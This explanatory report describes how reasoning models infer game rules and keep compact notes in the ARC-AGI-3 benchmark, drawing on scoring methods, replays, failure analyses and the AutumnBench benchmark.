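# Symbolic world models that reasoning models build in unfamiliar environments

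## The test environments and the meaning of "world model"

In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence for AI systems, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the language model GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models. According to ARC Prize, Astra expressed a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning its moves.

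A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict what its actions will do. It is symbolic when it consists of discrete named parts, such as objects, variables and rules, that the agent can recombine. For example, the written rules of chess take up only a page or two, but they determine the result of any legal move, even in positions nobody has ever reached. AI systems have used symbolic models for decades, but people usually supplied the symbols. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) points out that even WorldCoder, a 2024 system that learned its environment's dynamics as a program, relied on a ready-made symbolic description of the scene. In ARC Prize's games, an agent gets no such description and has to decide for itself what the objects are.

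Astra's notes are output that anyone can read, but they do not necessarily match the computation that chose its moves. That computation took place inside a neural network and is much harder to inspect.

### Language models and harnesses

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It writes by predicting one token after another. Training adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed after training. When the network processes a text, it computes activations, which are intermediate numbers that depend on that text. The context window is the maximum amount of text the network can take into account at once.

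A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out intermediate working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Providers may hide the trace, in which case outsiders see only the agent's move and perhaps a short comment.

A language model only turns input into text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness supplies the observations, passes on the model's actions, and controls what the model keeps from earlier turns. Controlling what the model keeps is important because one screen of an ARC-AGI-3 game has 4,096 cells and two hundred screens have more than 800,000, enough to crowd a context window. Some harnesses also add tools, instructions or whole strategies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of the game TR87 without a purpose-built harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, but on another game, BP35, it scored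 0.0% either way.

ARC Prize uses two general-purpose harnesses for its own tests. The Standard harness is the same for every provider, and with it a model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's unreadable reasoning state between requests and shortens long conversations by compaction, which replaces their older parts with a more compact stored form. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

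### The games

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 turn-based games. The player, human or machine, sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and acts by pressing keys or clicking on a cell. A model using ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* clicks by giving two coordinates between 0 and 63. The player knows which inputs are available but is not told what they do, what the rules are, or what the goal is. The prompt that ARC Prize published with the benchmark begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest explains only how to submit an action and that the whole reply carries over to the next turn.

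Each game has a four-character code and several levels; BP35 has nine. Later levels introduce new mechanisms or combine familiar ones in new ways, so repeating a winning sequence from level two is of little use on level five, though understanding why it worked may help. An attempt ends when the player completes the level or gets a game over, and after a game over the player tries again. According to *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent cannot restart the whole game for a better run or return to a level it has finished.

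The designers restricted the games to what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the notions of object and space, and kept out language and specialist facts. They also screened the games for luck, aiming for random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. The mechanics are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. This makes models easier to build, because a single failed prediction shows that something in the model is wrong, whereas in a less predictable environment it may just be noise.

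ARC Prize has published 25 of the games as a demonstration set and holds back two sets of 55. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models through their providers' interfaces, which carries a small risk of leakage, and the fully private set for its competition. The public games are deliberately easier than the private ones and have little overlap with them in mechanics, so ARC Prize leaves public-set scores off its official leaderboard. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) repeats ARC Prize's warning that developers' self-reported scores are not evidence of progress towards artificial general intelligence.

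Most of the play that outsiders can examine in detail nevertheless comes from the public games. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) gathered 250 published playthroughs by language-model agents, all from the 25 public games. The most detailed evidence of how agents work therefore comes from different games than the best test of what they can do.

### The human baseline and the score

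To test people on the games, ARC Prize invited members of the public to 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. They received the same prompt and list of actions as the AI systems, played each game once, and earned about $130 per session plus $5 for every game they solved. A game entered the benchmark only if at least two people, out of a panel of around ten, completed all its levels. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each game, not that everyone who played it did. All ten people who played R11L finished it, but only two of the 14 who played BP35 did.

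For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they used and takes the upper median as the baseline. If four or five people completed the level, the baseline is the third-place player's action count. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but found that one lucky early choice could then set the baseline for everyone. The ranking excludes people who gave up, so the baseline on hard levels describes only successful players, and sometimes very few of them. Only two people completed the last level of BP35, so by this rule its baseline would be the higher of their two action counts.

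The score is Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For level number $l$ of a game, let $h_l$ be the human baseline and $a_l$ the number of actions the agent took. The level score is

$$S_l = \left[\min\left(h_l / a_l,\ 1.15\right)\right]^2$$

and an unfinished level scores zero. Take an invented example, the third level of a five-level game, where the baseline is 18 actions and the agent needs 24. The ratio is 0.75, and the level score is 0.75², or 56.25%. With 36 actions, twice the baseline, the agent would have earned only 25%.

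If game $e$ has $n$ levels and the agent completes the first $k$, the game score is

$$E_e = \min\left(\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + k}{1 + 2 + \dots + n},\ \frac{1\,S_1 + 2\,S_2 + \dots + k\,S_k}{1 + 2 + \dots + n}\right)$$

so that each level counts in proportion to its number. The invented level has a weight of 3/15 and adds 11.25 percentage points to the score of its game. The first term is a ceiling: an agent that finishes four levels out of five cannot get more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however well it played them. The total is the plain average over the set $D$ of games:

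$$T = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{e \in D} E_e$$

The cap is defined slightly inconsistently. The formula applies it before squaring, which allows a level score of 1.15², or about 1.32, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the maximum level score as 1.15. Under either definition, very efficient play on one level can make up for poor play on another. An agent that scores 100% has completed every level but may have fallen short of the human baseline on some of them.

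RHAE counts only inputs that reach the game as actions. Reasoning steps and calls to outside tools do not count against the score, although ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run alongside it. The official tests also stop an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. These rules favour an agent that can work out the effect of a move before making it, because simulating moves can save it from wasting actions in the game. RHAE does not measure whether the agent made predictions or what they were.

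### What a world model has to contain

The idea is much older than language models. In the twentieth century, the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the mind uses "small-scale models" of reality to anticipate events. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) popularized the phrase in machine learning with *World Models*. They trained a large neural network to form a compressed representation of a game-like environment and predict how it would develop, then trained a much smaller controller to act using that network. According to a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), also titled *World Models*, some researchers still use the term for a learned transition function together with a reward predictor, while others now use it for many kinds of general-purpose simulators.

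The narrower sense suits ARC-AGI-3. Courtis and colleagues write the situation of the player as

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t), \qquad \omega_t = g(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the game at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $\omega_t$ what appears on the screen. $T$ is the transition function: state and action go in, the next state comes out. One more piece is necessary, a goal test $G$ that returns 1 if the level is won and 0 if it is not. The game conceals $T$, $G$ and even the list of variables that make up the state. A world model for such a game is an estimate of $T$ and $G$, and with both in hand an agent can plan by applying $T$ to one imagined action after another until $G$ returns 1.

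The screen may not show the full state of the environment. For example, a picture of a guard halfway along a corridor may not show which way the guard is walking, and a player who ignores the direction will find that identical screens lead to different outcomes. Building a world model therefore includes noticing when the model lacks a variable.

Liu and colleagues break the transition function into mechanisms. Each mechanism has a condition on the current state and action, and an effect on particular variables when the condition holds. Four of those they list for BP35 read roughly as follows:

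- If the player presses left and the cell to the left is clear, the figure moves one cell left.
- If the player presses left and a solid block stands there, the figure's horizontal position stays the same.
- If gravity points up and the cell above is clear, the figure moves up.
- If the player clicks a green support, the support disappears.

Suppose gravity points up and a green support sits directly above the figure. A player who knows the rules for supports and gravity can infer that clicking the support should send the figure upward, without having seen it happen. The model is symbolic because its rules can be recombined in this way. Liu and colleagues count 354 mechanisms in the 25 public games, about 14 per game.

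A program can predict accurately without any of this. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, and their own criteria concern what happens inside a network instead of how well it performs. These criteria are weaker than the definition above because they require the network to represent only the current state of the world, and the paper leaves the effects of actions to later work. A network could meet them by keeping track of where everything is, even if it couldn't predict what a click will do.

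An agent may also choose good actions without a reusable transition function. *Tycho* (2026), which describes another agent for these games, contrasts writing the inferred rule as a program with choosing the next action directly from the current screen and the record of play. Two agents using these different methods could make the same moves and earn the same RHAE.

### Where a world model can lie

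A language-model agent can store what it knows about a game in its weights, in its activations during the run, and in text or code outside the network. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) similarly divides the memory of such systems into fixed, working and external memory.

The weights hold what the network absorbed in training, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes as statistical regularities, knowledge of the world and habits of reasoning, compressed into one set of numbers that serves millions of users. Playing a game does not change the weights, so if a game is really new, the agent must hold its particular rules in its activations or in text. (For the public games, it is difficult to establish whether a given game was new to a given model.) The weights still contribute a great deal, including general ideas such as gravity, walls and keys, and knowledge of existing games. For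 example, one agent in Liu and colleagues' collection compared the game LF52 to peg solitaire. During play, the agent has to work out which of these ideas apply and how they fit together.

Activations last only as long as the run that produces them, unless the harness or the provider stores them. Text is more durable, whether it is a line of notes or what *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* calls an executable world model, a lasting hypothesis about the game that the agent has written as runnable code. A reasoning trace falls in between because it is text but often disappears after the turn in which the model wrote it. *Embodied AI Agents* counts it as a kind of external working memory.

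Text affects the agent's next move only if it is executed or read. A program can run on its own and return a plan, but a note has to go back into the context window, where the network turns it into activations again. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) points out that this takes computation at every step, since the network reprocesses whatever is in the window. A rule can therefore be in the notes without influencing the next move. The agent can also follow a rule that it never wrote down and that is present only in its activations.

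A model may make no use of a rule even when researchers can find that rule in its activations. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) examined structures that models with publicly available weights had picked up from the text in front of them. The activations encoded these structures, but the models made little use of them, either in predicting the next token or in tasks that required an adaptable model of a small world.

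## How a model infers the rules of a new game

A player starts an ARC-AGI-3 game with one picture and a few unlabelled inputs, and learns the rules by trying actions and comparing each new picture with the last. Claude Opus 4.8 had found the main rule of the game AR25 by the fifth frame, according to ARC Prize's thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model wrote that a blue shape had moved three cells left while an orange one moved three cells right, and that the two were mirror images about column 31.

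### From a changed picture to a rule

The model infers such a rule from the cells that changed colour between two frames. Nothing in these games changes between actions, so every change results either from the last action or from a rule that runs on every turn. The model has to try at least two different actions to tell which. For example, if a bar at the edge of the screen shrinks whichever key the player presses, it shrinks because of a rule that runs on every turn.

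Opus 4.8 described the change in AR25 as the movement of two shapes instead of listing recoloured cells. To do that, a player needs the core knowledge that the designers built the games on. The benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists this knowledge: objects persist, move, collide and hide one another; shapes can have symmetries, rotations and holes; things fall and bounce; and some objects pursue goals. A player who divides the scene into objects wrongly will make little progress. In the game DC22, Opus 4.8's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, took 295 actions and issued 17 resets without identifying the figure it controlled.

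The next step is to propose a rule that goes beyond the observation. If $x$ is the column of a blue cell, mirroring about column 31 puts its orange counterpart in column

$$x' = 62 - x$$

for any $x$. A blue cell in column 20 has its counterpart in column 42, and when the blue cell moves to column 17, the orange one has to move to column 45.

One observation usually fits several rules. If blue moves left and orange moves right, orange could be blue's reflection in a vertical line, or it could always move in the opposite direction to blue. Pressing up would distinguish the two rules, because a reflection would move up with blue, while a shape that always moves the opposite way would move down. Pressing left again would not, because orange moves right under both. A useful experiment is an action for which the remaining rules predict different results, but every action counts against the score.

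The rule then has to work on the next level. In AR25, the second level introduces a mirror line that the player can move. As long as the line stays vertical, the general form $x' = 2c - x$ still holds, where $c$ is the column of the line, and only $c$ changes. A player who remembered only that the two columns add up to 62 would have to work out the rule again.

### Why compact rules matter

Since many rules fit any short record of play, a player needs a reason to prefer one over another. The principle of minimum description length, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to prefer the rule that gives the shortest complete description of what happened. For a rule $H$ and a record of observations $D$, the quantity to minimise is

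$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits it takes to write down the rule and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number of further bits it takes to recover the observed results with the rule's help. In a deterministic game, a rule that predicts every result leaves the second term at zero, and each wrong prediction adds a correction. A simple rule that is often wrong therefore does badly, and so does a very long rule that is never wrong.

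In a hypothetical game, four keys move one figure on a board of 10 by 10 cells. A player could record the game as a lookup table that gives the next position for each combination of position and key. Each of the table's 400 entries names one of 100 positions, which takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.64 bits, so the whole table needs about 2,660 bits.

Alternatively, the player could write down one displacement per key, such as "one column left", and a clause for what happens at the edge. If a displacement can be anything up to nine cells in either direction, both horizontally and vertically, there are 19 × 19 = 361 possibilities, and choosing one takes about 8.5 bits. Two more bits are enough to choose among four kinds of edge, where the figure stops, reappears on the opposite side, bounces back or dies. The complete rule comes to about 36 bits. (This leaves out the cost of a language that has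 words for "displacement" and "edge", which a language model already has from its training.)

Suppose the player has now seen 20 different moves. The table and the rule both fit all 20. The table's other 380 entries are blank, and any way of filling them in would fit the observed moves equally well, whereas the rule's four displacements and edge clause cover every case. The rule is also shorter than the 20 known entries, which take about 133 bits, and it is already the shorter description by the sixth observed move.

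A short rule can still be wrong. Suppose each of four keys moves a figure one cell in a different direction on a 10-by-10 board. Only 40 of the 400 combinations of position and key would take the figure off the board. If the player has stayed near the middle, a rule that the figure stops at the edge and a rule that it wraps around to the opposite side fit the observed moves equally well. Both rules also take the same number of bits to describe, so the player can't use description length to choose between them. To find out which is right, the player has to move the figure to an edge and press the key that would take it off the board.

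The same arithmetic helps the player decide when to add to a rule. Suppose the figure fails to enter column 7, although the rule says it should. Recording this as an exception takes about 15 bits: 8.6 to pick out one of the 400 cases and 6.6 for the result. If the whole column is a wall, the 20 exceptions take about 306 bits. "Column 7 is solid" takes little more than the 4.3 bits needed to pick one line from the ten rows and ten columns. After a failure or two, the wall is the better guess, and it also covers cells that the player has never tried to enter.

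ARC Prize used a related idea to check that its games differ from one another. If a single program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together, the designers considered the games too similar. Minimum description length is a standard for comparing rules, wherever they came from, and its use here does not imply that a language model calculates description lengths while it plays. Some agent designers pursue shorter descriptions directly by telling the agent to simplify its code.

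### What went wrong in 160 replays

In early 2026, even the best models rarely completed these steps. The most detailed account of their failures is ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026), which covers 160 replays and reasoning traces. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%.

ARC Prize downloaded the logs of both models' runs on the public games and wrote out a winning strategy for each game. It then asked two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to compare the models' reasoning with those strategies. The agents looked for patterns across all of one model's games and then across both models, and a person checked the findings by hand. Language models from the same companies as the models that played therefore did much of the reading. ARC Prize published examples of each type of failure and identified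 the most common type, but gave no counts.

The traces also came from different conditions. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the scored runs, so ARC Prize ran it again in a separate "analysis mode" meant to draw out fuller descriptions of how the model interpreted a game and what it planned to try. These traces can suggest why the model did badly, but they do not come from the runs that scored 0.43%.

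The most common failure was to identify an action's effect without working out its role in the game. ARC Prize labels this "true local effect, false world model". In CD82, the player has to turn a bucket and then dip it in paint to recreate a target in the top left corner. By step 4, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key rotated the bucket, and by step 6 it had observed another key pour or dip paint, but it never connected the two actions and scored 0%. In CN04, it correctly found at step 23 that it could rotate a shape and then place it, but it tried to make whole shapes overlap and mistook changes in the top row for progress. In both games, Opus had learned part of the transition function but not the goal test.

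Both models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones, among them Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 interpreted CD82 in terms of falling sand and Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading colours. It took LS20, which is about combinations of keys, for the ball-and-paddle game Breakout, and scored 0%. Description length helps explain why such analogies are tempting. The word "Breakout" stands for a set of rules that the model already has in its weights, so it is a short description. It loses that advantage once the player also counts the predictions that fail, but the models kept using actions on features that the games did not have.

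Winning a level did not correct these mistakes. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of KA59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The level was easy enough to win despite this error. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus decided that clicking each target would fill it and never corrected the mistake. In AR25, it recognised the mirrored movement by step 4 and discovered at step 227 of the run that the mirror line could move, but then invented rules about punching holes and needing a flip. It scored 2.04% on KA59 and 0.15% on AR25.

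Winning a first level is weak evidence that a model understands the game, because first levels serve as tutorials and the designers accept an occasional lucky win. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the chance that random play wins the first level of LS20 at 1 in 355.

According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 compressed wrongly, while GPT-5.5 failed to compress. Opus was quicker to find a mechanism and settle on a short theory, but the theory was often false and Opus acted on it aggressively. GPT-5.5 considered a wider range of ideas, which made it more likely to mention the right one but less likely to turn it into a plan. In AR25, it identified the mirror effect but kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, suggesting Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In KA59, it correctly identified two target outlines and a second character that the player could switch to, but never committed to that interpretation.

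A player on the 10 by 10 board compresses the record wrongly if they decide that the edge wraps around and keep planning routes across it after the figure has stopped there twice. Their rule is short, but they have to keep adding corrections to it. A player who considers every possible kind of edge and never chooses one fails to compress the record at all, and has no rule for planning a route.

The contrast is plausible, but it is based only on reading, since ARC Prize did not calculate any description lengths. The analysis mode may also have exaggerated it, because encouraging a model to describe its interpretations is likely to produce more of them, and only GPT-5.5 played in that mode.

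### How rule inference changed in later models

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.50%. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% at the beginning of June, in a test that cost about $10,000. It cleared the first level of the game AR25 in 24 actions, where Opus 4.7 had needed 136. In DC22, it worked out by frame 30 that switches connected the parts of the maze, and it cleared three levels. On the fourth, it used about 490 actions on long runs of identical clicks and on testing five theories that contradicted one another.

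ARC Prize presented this collapse after early success as a new type of failure that Opus 4.7 had not got far enough to show, although a month earlier it had described something very similar in Opus 4.7's play on KA59. Its two accounts of AR25 also conflict. In May, it reported that Opus 4.7 had correctly identified the mirrored movement by step 4. In June, it reported that the model had got through the first level by brute force and never stated the rule. The accounts may refer to different runs, but the conflict is a reason not to rely heavily on any single interpretation of a trace.

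A change of prompt makes scores from this period harder to compare. Under the original prompt, models from OpenAI and Google tended to reply with only an action, such as "ACTION1". Only the reply carried over to the next turn, so these models passed on none of their reasoning when they answered this way. Starting with the Opus 4.8 test, ARC Prize told models in the prompt that their replies would carry over. It did not re-test the six models it had already scored, because it expected that to cost $40,000. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% under the old prompt, so part of the gain by OpenAI's next model may come from the new prompt.

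That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% and was the first frontier model to solve a whole game in ARC Prize's verified tests. ARC Prize attributes the improvement to better orientation in a new environment rather than better execution, in notes quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Sol almost always worked out the core mechanics. In LP85, for example, it found that it could move one tile a step aside so that a loop could move another tile without disturbing the first. When it lost, it failed later, as the chain of inference grew longer and it could not combine what it had learned into a working plan.

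On that account, finding the rules was no longer the main obstacle, even for a model that scored below 10%. However, some of what looked like poor planning may have been poor memory. OpenAI reported in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that Sol did roughly three times as well when it retained its earlier reasoning and used compaction, though the games were no easier. A low score with the Standard harness can therefore mean that a model never found a rule, or that it found one and did not retain it.

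Claude Opus 5 then made a much larger jump. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it scored 30.16% on 24 July at High reasoning effort and beat five public games that no model had beaten before. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, ARC Prize's researchers also saw a new behavior: the model translated the games into algebraic notation and formulated equations for reflections on its own. An equation such as $x' = 2c - x$ is a better rule to carry forward than a sentence about column 31 because it works for any position of the mirror line. But better reasoning could have produced both the notation and the higher score without either causing the other. ARC Prize later found denser, more precise notation of this kind in GPT-6 Astra's notes.

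### AutumnBench

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on both learning the rules and using them to win. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to test the learning more directly in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, most of them 16 by 16 cells. They include Atari-like games, simulations of plant growth and the strategy game Nim. Seventeen of the worlds involve chance, so the same action in the same state can have different results.

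The player first explores a world without any goal or reward, for as long as it likes, and can reset the world at any time. It then takes a test in a world derived from the one it explored. The paper writes this as

$$\tau(M, \xi) = (M', R, H)$$

where $M$ is the original world, $\xi$ the details of the test, $M'$ the world in which the test takes place, $R$ the scoring rule and $H$ the number of steps. The player knows in advance what kind of test $\tau$ will produce but not the details $\xi$, so it has to learn how the world works in general. Each world comes with three kinds of test, which makes 129 problems:

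- In masked-frame prediction, the player watches a sequence of frames with some parts hidden and chooses from six options what belongs in the hidden part of the last frame.
- In change detection, one of the rules changes during play, and the player has to say when. A late answer earns partial credit and a premature one earns nothing.
- In planning, the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resets.

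Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The human score was higher than every model's in all 43 worlds and on all three kinds of test. The gap persisted under several wordings of the prompt, although the wording affected the models' scores. The models' average scores rose steadily with cost per problem in 25 of the worlds but not in the other 18.

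The human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 people's results. The researchers chose this measure because much of the variation seemed to reflect effort instead of ability. On a problem with only right and wrong answers, five correct answers out of 20 are enough for full marks. Each model had one attempt. The comparison shows what an attentive person can do, but it overstates a typical participant's lead over the models. All five models predate the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026, so the gap may not be the same size for newer models such as Opus 5.

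The exploration records help explain the gap. People reset each of the 43 worlds at least once. Claude 4 Sonnet did not reset 31 of them at all, while o3 failed to reset only three. After a reset, people tended to replay much of what they had done before it. The overlap between their actions before and after averaged 0.637, compared with 0.188 to 0.360 for the models. The researchers conjecture that people were repeating a sequence with one change, which is a good way to find out which action caused an effect. They acknowledge that the association does not establish that resets caused the better scores.

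Their figures on resets and waiting are less informative. Each made up 12.5% of people's actions, while the two combined made up less than 7% of every model's. But these are shares of distinct actions, and clicking each cell counts as a separate action, so a model that clicks in many places lowers its percentage without resetting any less often.

The models also had difficulty giving up a rule. In masked-frame problems, they sometimes recognised that the test contradicted what they had learned during exploration, but still tended to apply the old rule.

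## What the model carries from turn to turn: notes and hidden state

A language model begins each turn with only what the harness gives back to it, and loses anything else it had concluded, including rules it had worked out about the game. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same 55 semi-private games with two harnesses that carry over different information between turns. Astra's scores with the two harnesses differed by 35.9 to 80.5 percentage points, depending on the reasoning effort.

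### What the official harness kept

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) gives the most concrete account of how the official harness handled memory before ARC Prize began reporting results from the Provider Adapter harness. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each reply. After every action, the harness discarded that reasoning and kept the visible conversation, which consisted of the screens, the moves and the model's brief comments on them. On the next turn, the model had a record of what it had done but not of the plan behind it, unless it had put the plan in its reply.

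The visible conversation was also limited to 175,000 characters. Beyond that, the harness dropped the oldest messages, a method OpenAI calls rolling truncation. Each screen takes at least 4,096 characters, one per cell, so the conversation could hold at most 42 screens. By frame 219 of a game, the harness would have dropped at least the first 177.

The latest screen shows the model the current state of the board, but not the result of an experiment it ran a hundred moves ago or the remaining steps of a plan it has started. The model has to write these down. Old notes can drop out of its context along with old screens, so it may have to repeat them, which takes fewer tokens if the notes are short.

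### Astra's notes, symbol by symbol

ARC Prize published four examples of Astra's shorthand, three from the public game S5I5 and one from WA30:

- `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` (S5I5, frame 219)
- `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` (S5I5, frame 219)
- `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` (S5I5, frame 235)
- `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` (WA30, frame 708)

S5I5 appears from the notes to be a game in which the player clicks controls to lengthen, shorten and turn coloured parts. `L8` means level 8. The `hub` is a part that turns, and ARC Prize explains `q2` as a local rotation index, a number for the hub's position. The `q` may stand for "quarter turn", in which case `q2` is half a turn from where Astra started counting. `(8↓)` probably means that the part with colour 8 now points down. Astra refers to colours by number because the harness sends each screen as text,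 with a number for each cell's colour. `14=1` means that the colour-14 part is one unit long, and the published line breaks off there.

The plan from the same frame is a sequence of changes to two of these parts. If $\ell_c$ is the length of the part with colour $c$, it amounts to

$$\ell_8 := 3, \qquad \ell_{10} := 2, \qquad \ell_8 := 1$$

in that order. If only the final lengths mattered, there would be no reason to extend the colour-8 part to 3 and then shorten it to 1. Something must depend on its being long while the colour-10 part retracts. It might carry another part into position, for instance, or make room for one. Astra presumably expected some such effect when it wrote the plan, but the plan does not say what the effect is.

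The note from frame 235 lists buttons and what they do. A click at column 39, row 4 shortens the colour-9 part, a click at (59,11) lengthens the colour-14 part, and a click at (49,18) rotates something, presumably the hub. With this list, Astra can turn a step of the plan into a click without searching the screen for the right control.

In the WA30 note, `P` is the player's figure, which stands at (24,20), carries nothing and faces west. Astra wrote "Turn 5" when the game had reached frame 708, so it was not counting from the beginning of the game. It may have restarted the count with the level, a new attempt or the plan it was following. Such a count is useful in games where other things move on their own schedule.

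### Do the notes contain rules?

According to ARC Prize's summary, Astra "represented game mechanics as logical rules", but the four examples do not show this. They record a state, a plan, the positions of some controls, and a time with a position. Unlike the mechanisms that Liu and colleagues list, none of them includes both a condition and an effect.

The list of buttons comes closest to a general rule, since it implies that clicking at (39,4) shortens the colour-9 part, but this covers only one button on one level. A general rule would cover parts that Astra had not yet touched and specify what happens when something is in the way. An invented example in the same shorthand is `n+: len(n)+1 if next cell free`, where `n` can be any colour. None of the published notes contains a variable like `n` or an "if". The equations for reflections that researchers noticed in Claude Opus 5's play were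 general in this way, so on this point the published evidence is better for Opus 5, the earlier model.

Astra may well have written such rules. ARC Prize lists rules among the things Astra tracked, along with objects, coordinates and unfinished plans, and seems to have picked its examples to illustrate the notation. ARC Prize publishes replays of the exact runs, so anyone can look for more examples. The most convincing example would be a conditional line that Astra wrote before it encountered the case described, and then relied on when making a move.

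Failing to find a written rule in a replay would prove less than finding one. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the benchmarking software trims long outputs and reasoning to keep the data sent with each action within 16 KB. The full responses remain in the recordings of whoever ran the test. Notes as short as the four above would fit, but a rule in the middle of a long response might be cut. Astra may also not have needed to write down a rule that it could work out again from the screen. The lengths and button positions in its notes are easy to get wrong, and a model with limited room might record those and leave out what seems obvious.

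### How far the shorthand is a language

ARC Prize calls the notation a domain-specific language, normally a small computer language for one kind of task, but says it is more an improvised algebraic shorthand than a full programming language. (In a separate setup with a code interpreter, Astra also wrote actual programs.) The symbols of a language should keep their meanings and combine in new ways, and for these games they should also remain usable from one level to the next.

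The evidence on whether symbols keep their meanings is mixed. The number 14 refers to the same coloured part at frames 219 and 235, and 8 refers to the same part in the state and in the plan. However, `retract10` and `shorten8` seem to describe the same operation with different verbs in a single line, and 16 frames later the operation is written as a minus sign. The equals sign introduces a length in `14=1`, the position of a button in `14+=(59,11)` and the position of the player in the WA30 note. A human reader can cope with this, and evidently Astra can too, but a computer program would need one fixed rule for each symbol. Only the model has to interpret these notes, so no error message appears if a symbol changes meaning halfway through a game.

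Recombination is easier to see. Astra applies two different operations to the colour-8 part and one to the colour-10 part, each with a target length. A reader who understands these lines can write `extend14 to2`, which appears nowhere in the published notes, and know what it should mean. The examples don't include a case where Astra correctly predicted the result of a combination it had never tried.

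There is hardly any evidence about whether Astra reuses its notation across levels. Only one of the S5I5 notes names its level, and ARC Prize does not compare notes from two levels of the same game. Colour numbers and coordinates would recur anyway, because Astra took them from the screen text and the click format. Symbols that Astra had to choose itself, such as `q2`, would be better evidence. Someone with the S5I5 replay could collect every line that contains a `q` and check whether the number always matches the hub's position, including on levels with a different layout.

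### Retained reasoning and compaction

The Provider Adapter harness changes what the model receives at the start of a turn. With OpenAI's models, the harness sends the identifier of the previous response with each new request, and OpenAI's servers restore the private reasoning from earlier turns. The model can continue from that reasoning, but the harness operator never sees it.

Compaction replaces rolling truncation and stores a shortened history that is no more readable than the reasoning. Agentpedia, a guide for developers, describes compacted items as opaque and therefore advises developers to keep their own log of every action, so that the record of a game does not depend on what the model retains.

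Compaction loses information too. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, that each round can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed. For its coding product Codex, it has introduced an experimental alternative in which Astra keeps notes across context windows and can search earlier windows. Note-taking is therefore more than a workaround that the Standard harness forces on the model.

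### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort on the 25 public games with both retained reasoning and compaction. Sol scored 38.3%, compared with 13.3% under the official harness, and produced a sixth as many output tokens. It solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

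OpenAI also reports that Sol spent less time thinking before each action, since it no longer had to reinterpret the game each time, and that it followed more coherent strategies. OpenAI credits compaction with further improving both score and token use but gives no separate score for either setting, so it is unclear how much each contributed. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. Some of the improvement may therefore come from restoring the conditions Sol was trained in, and a model trained without retained reasoning might gain less.

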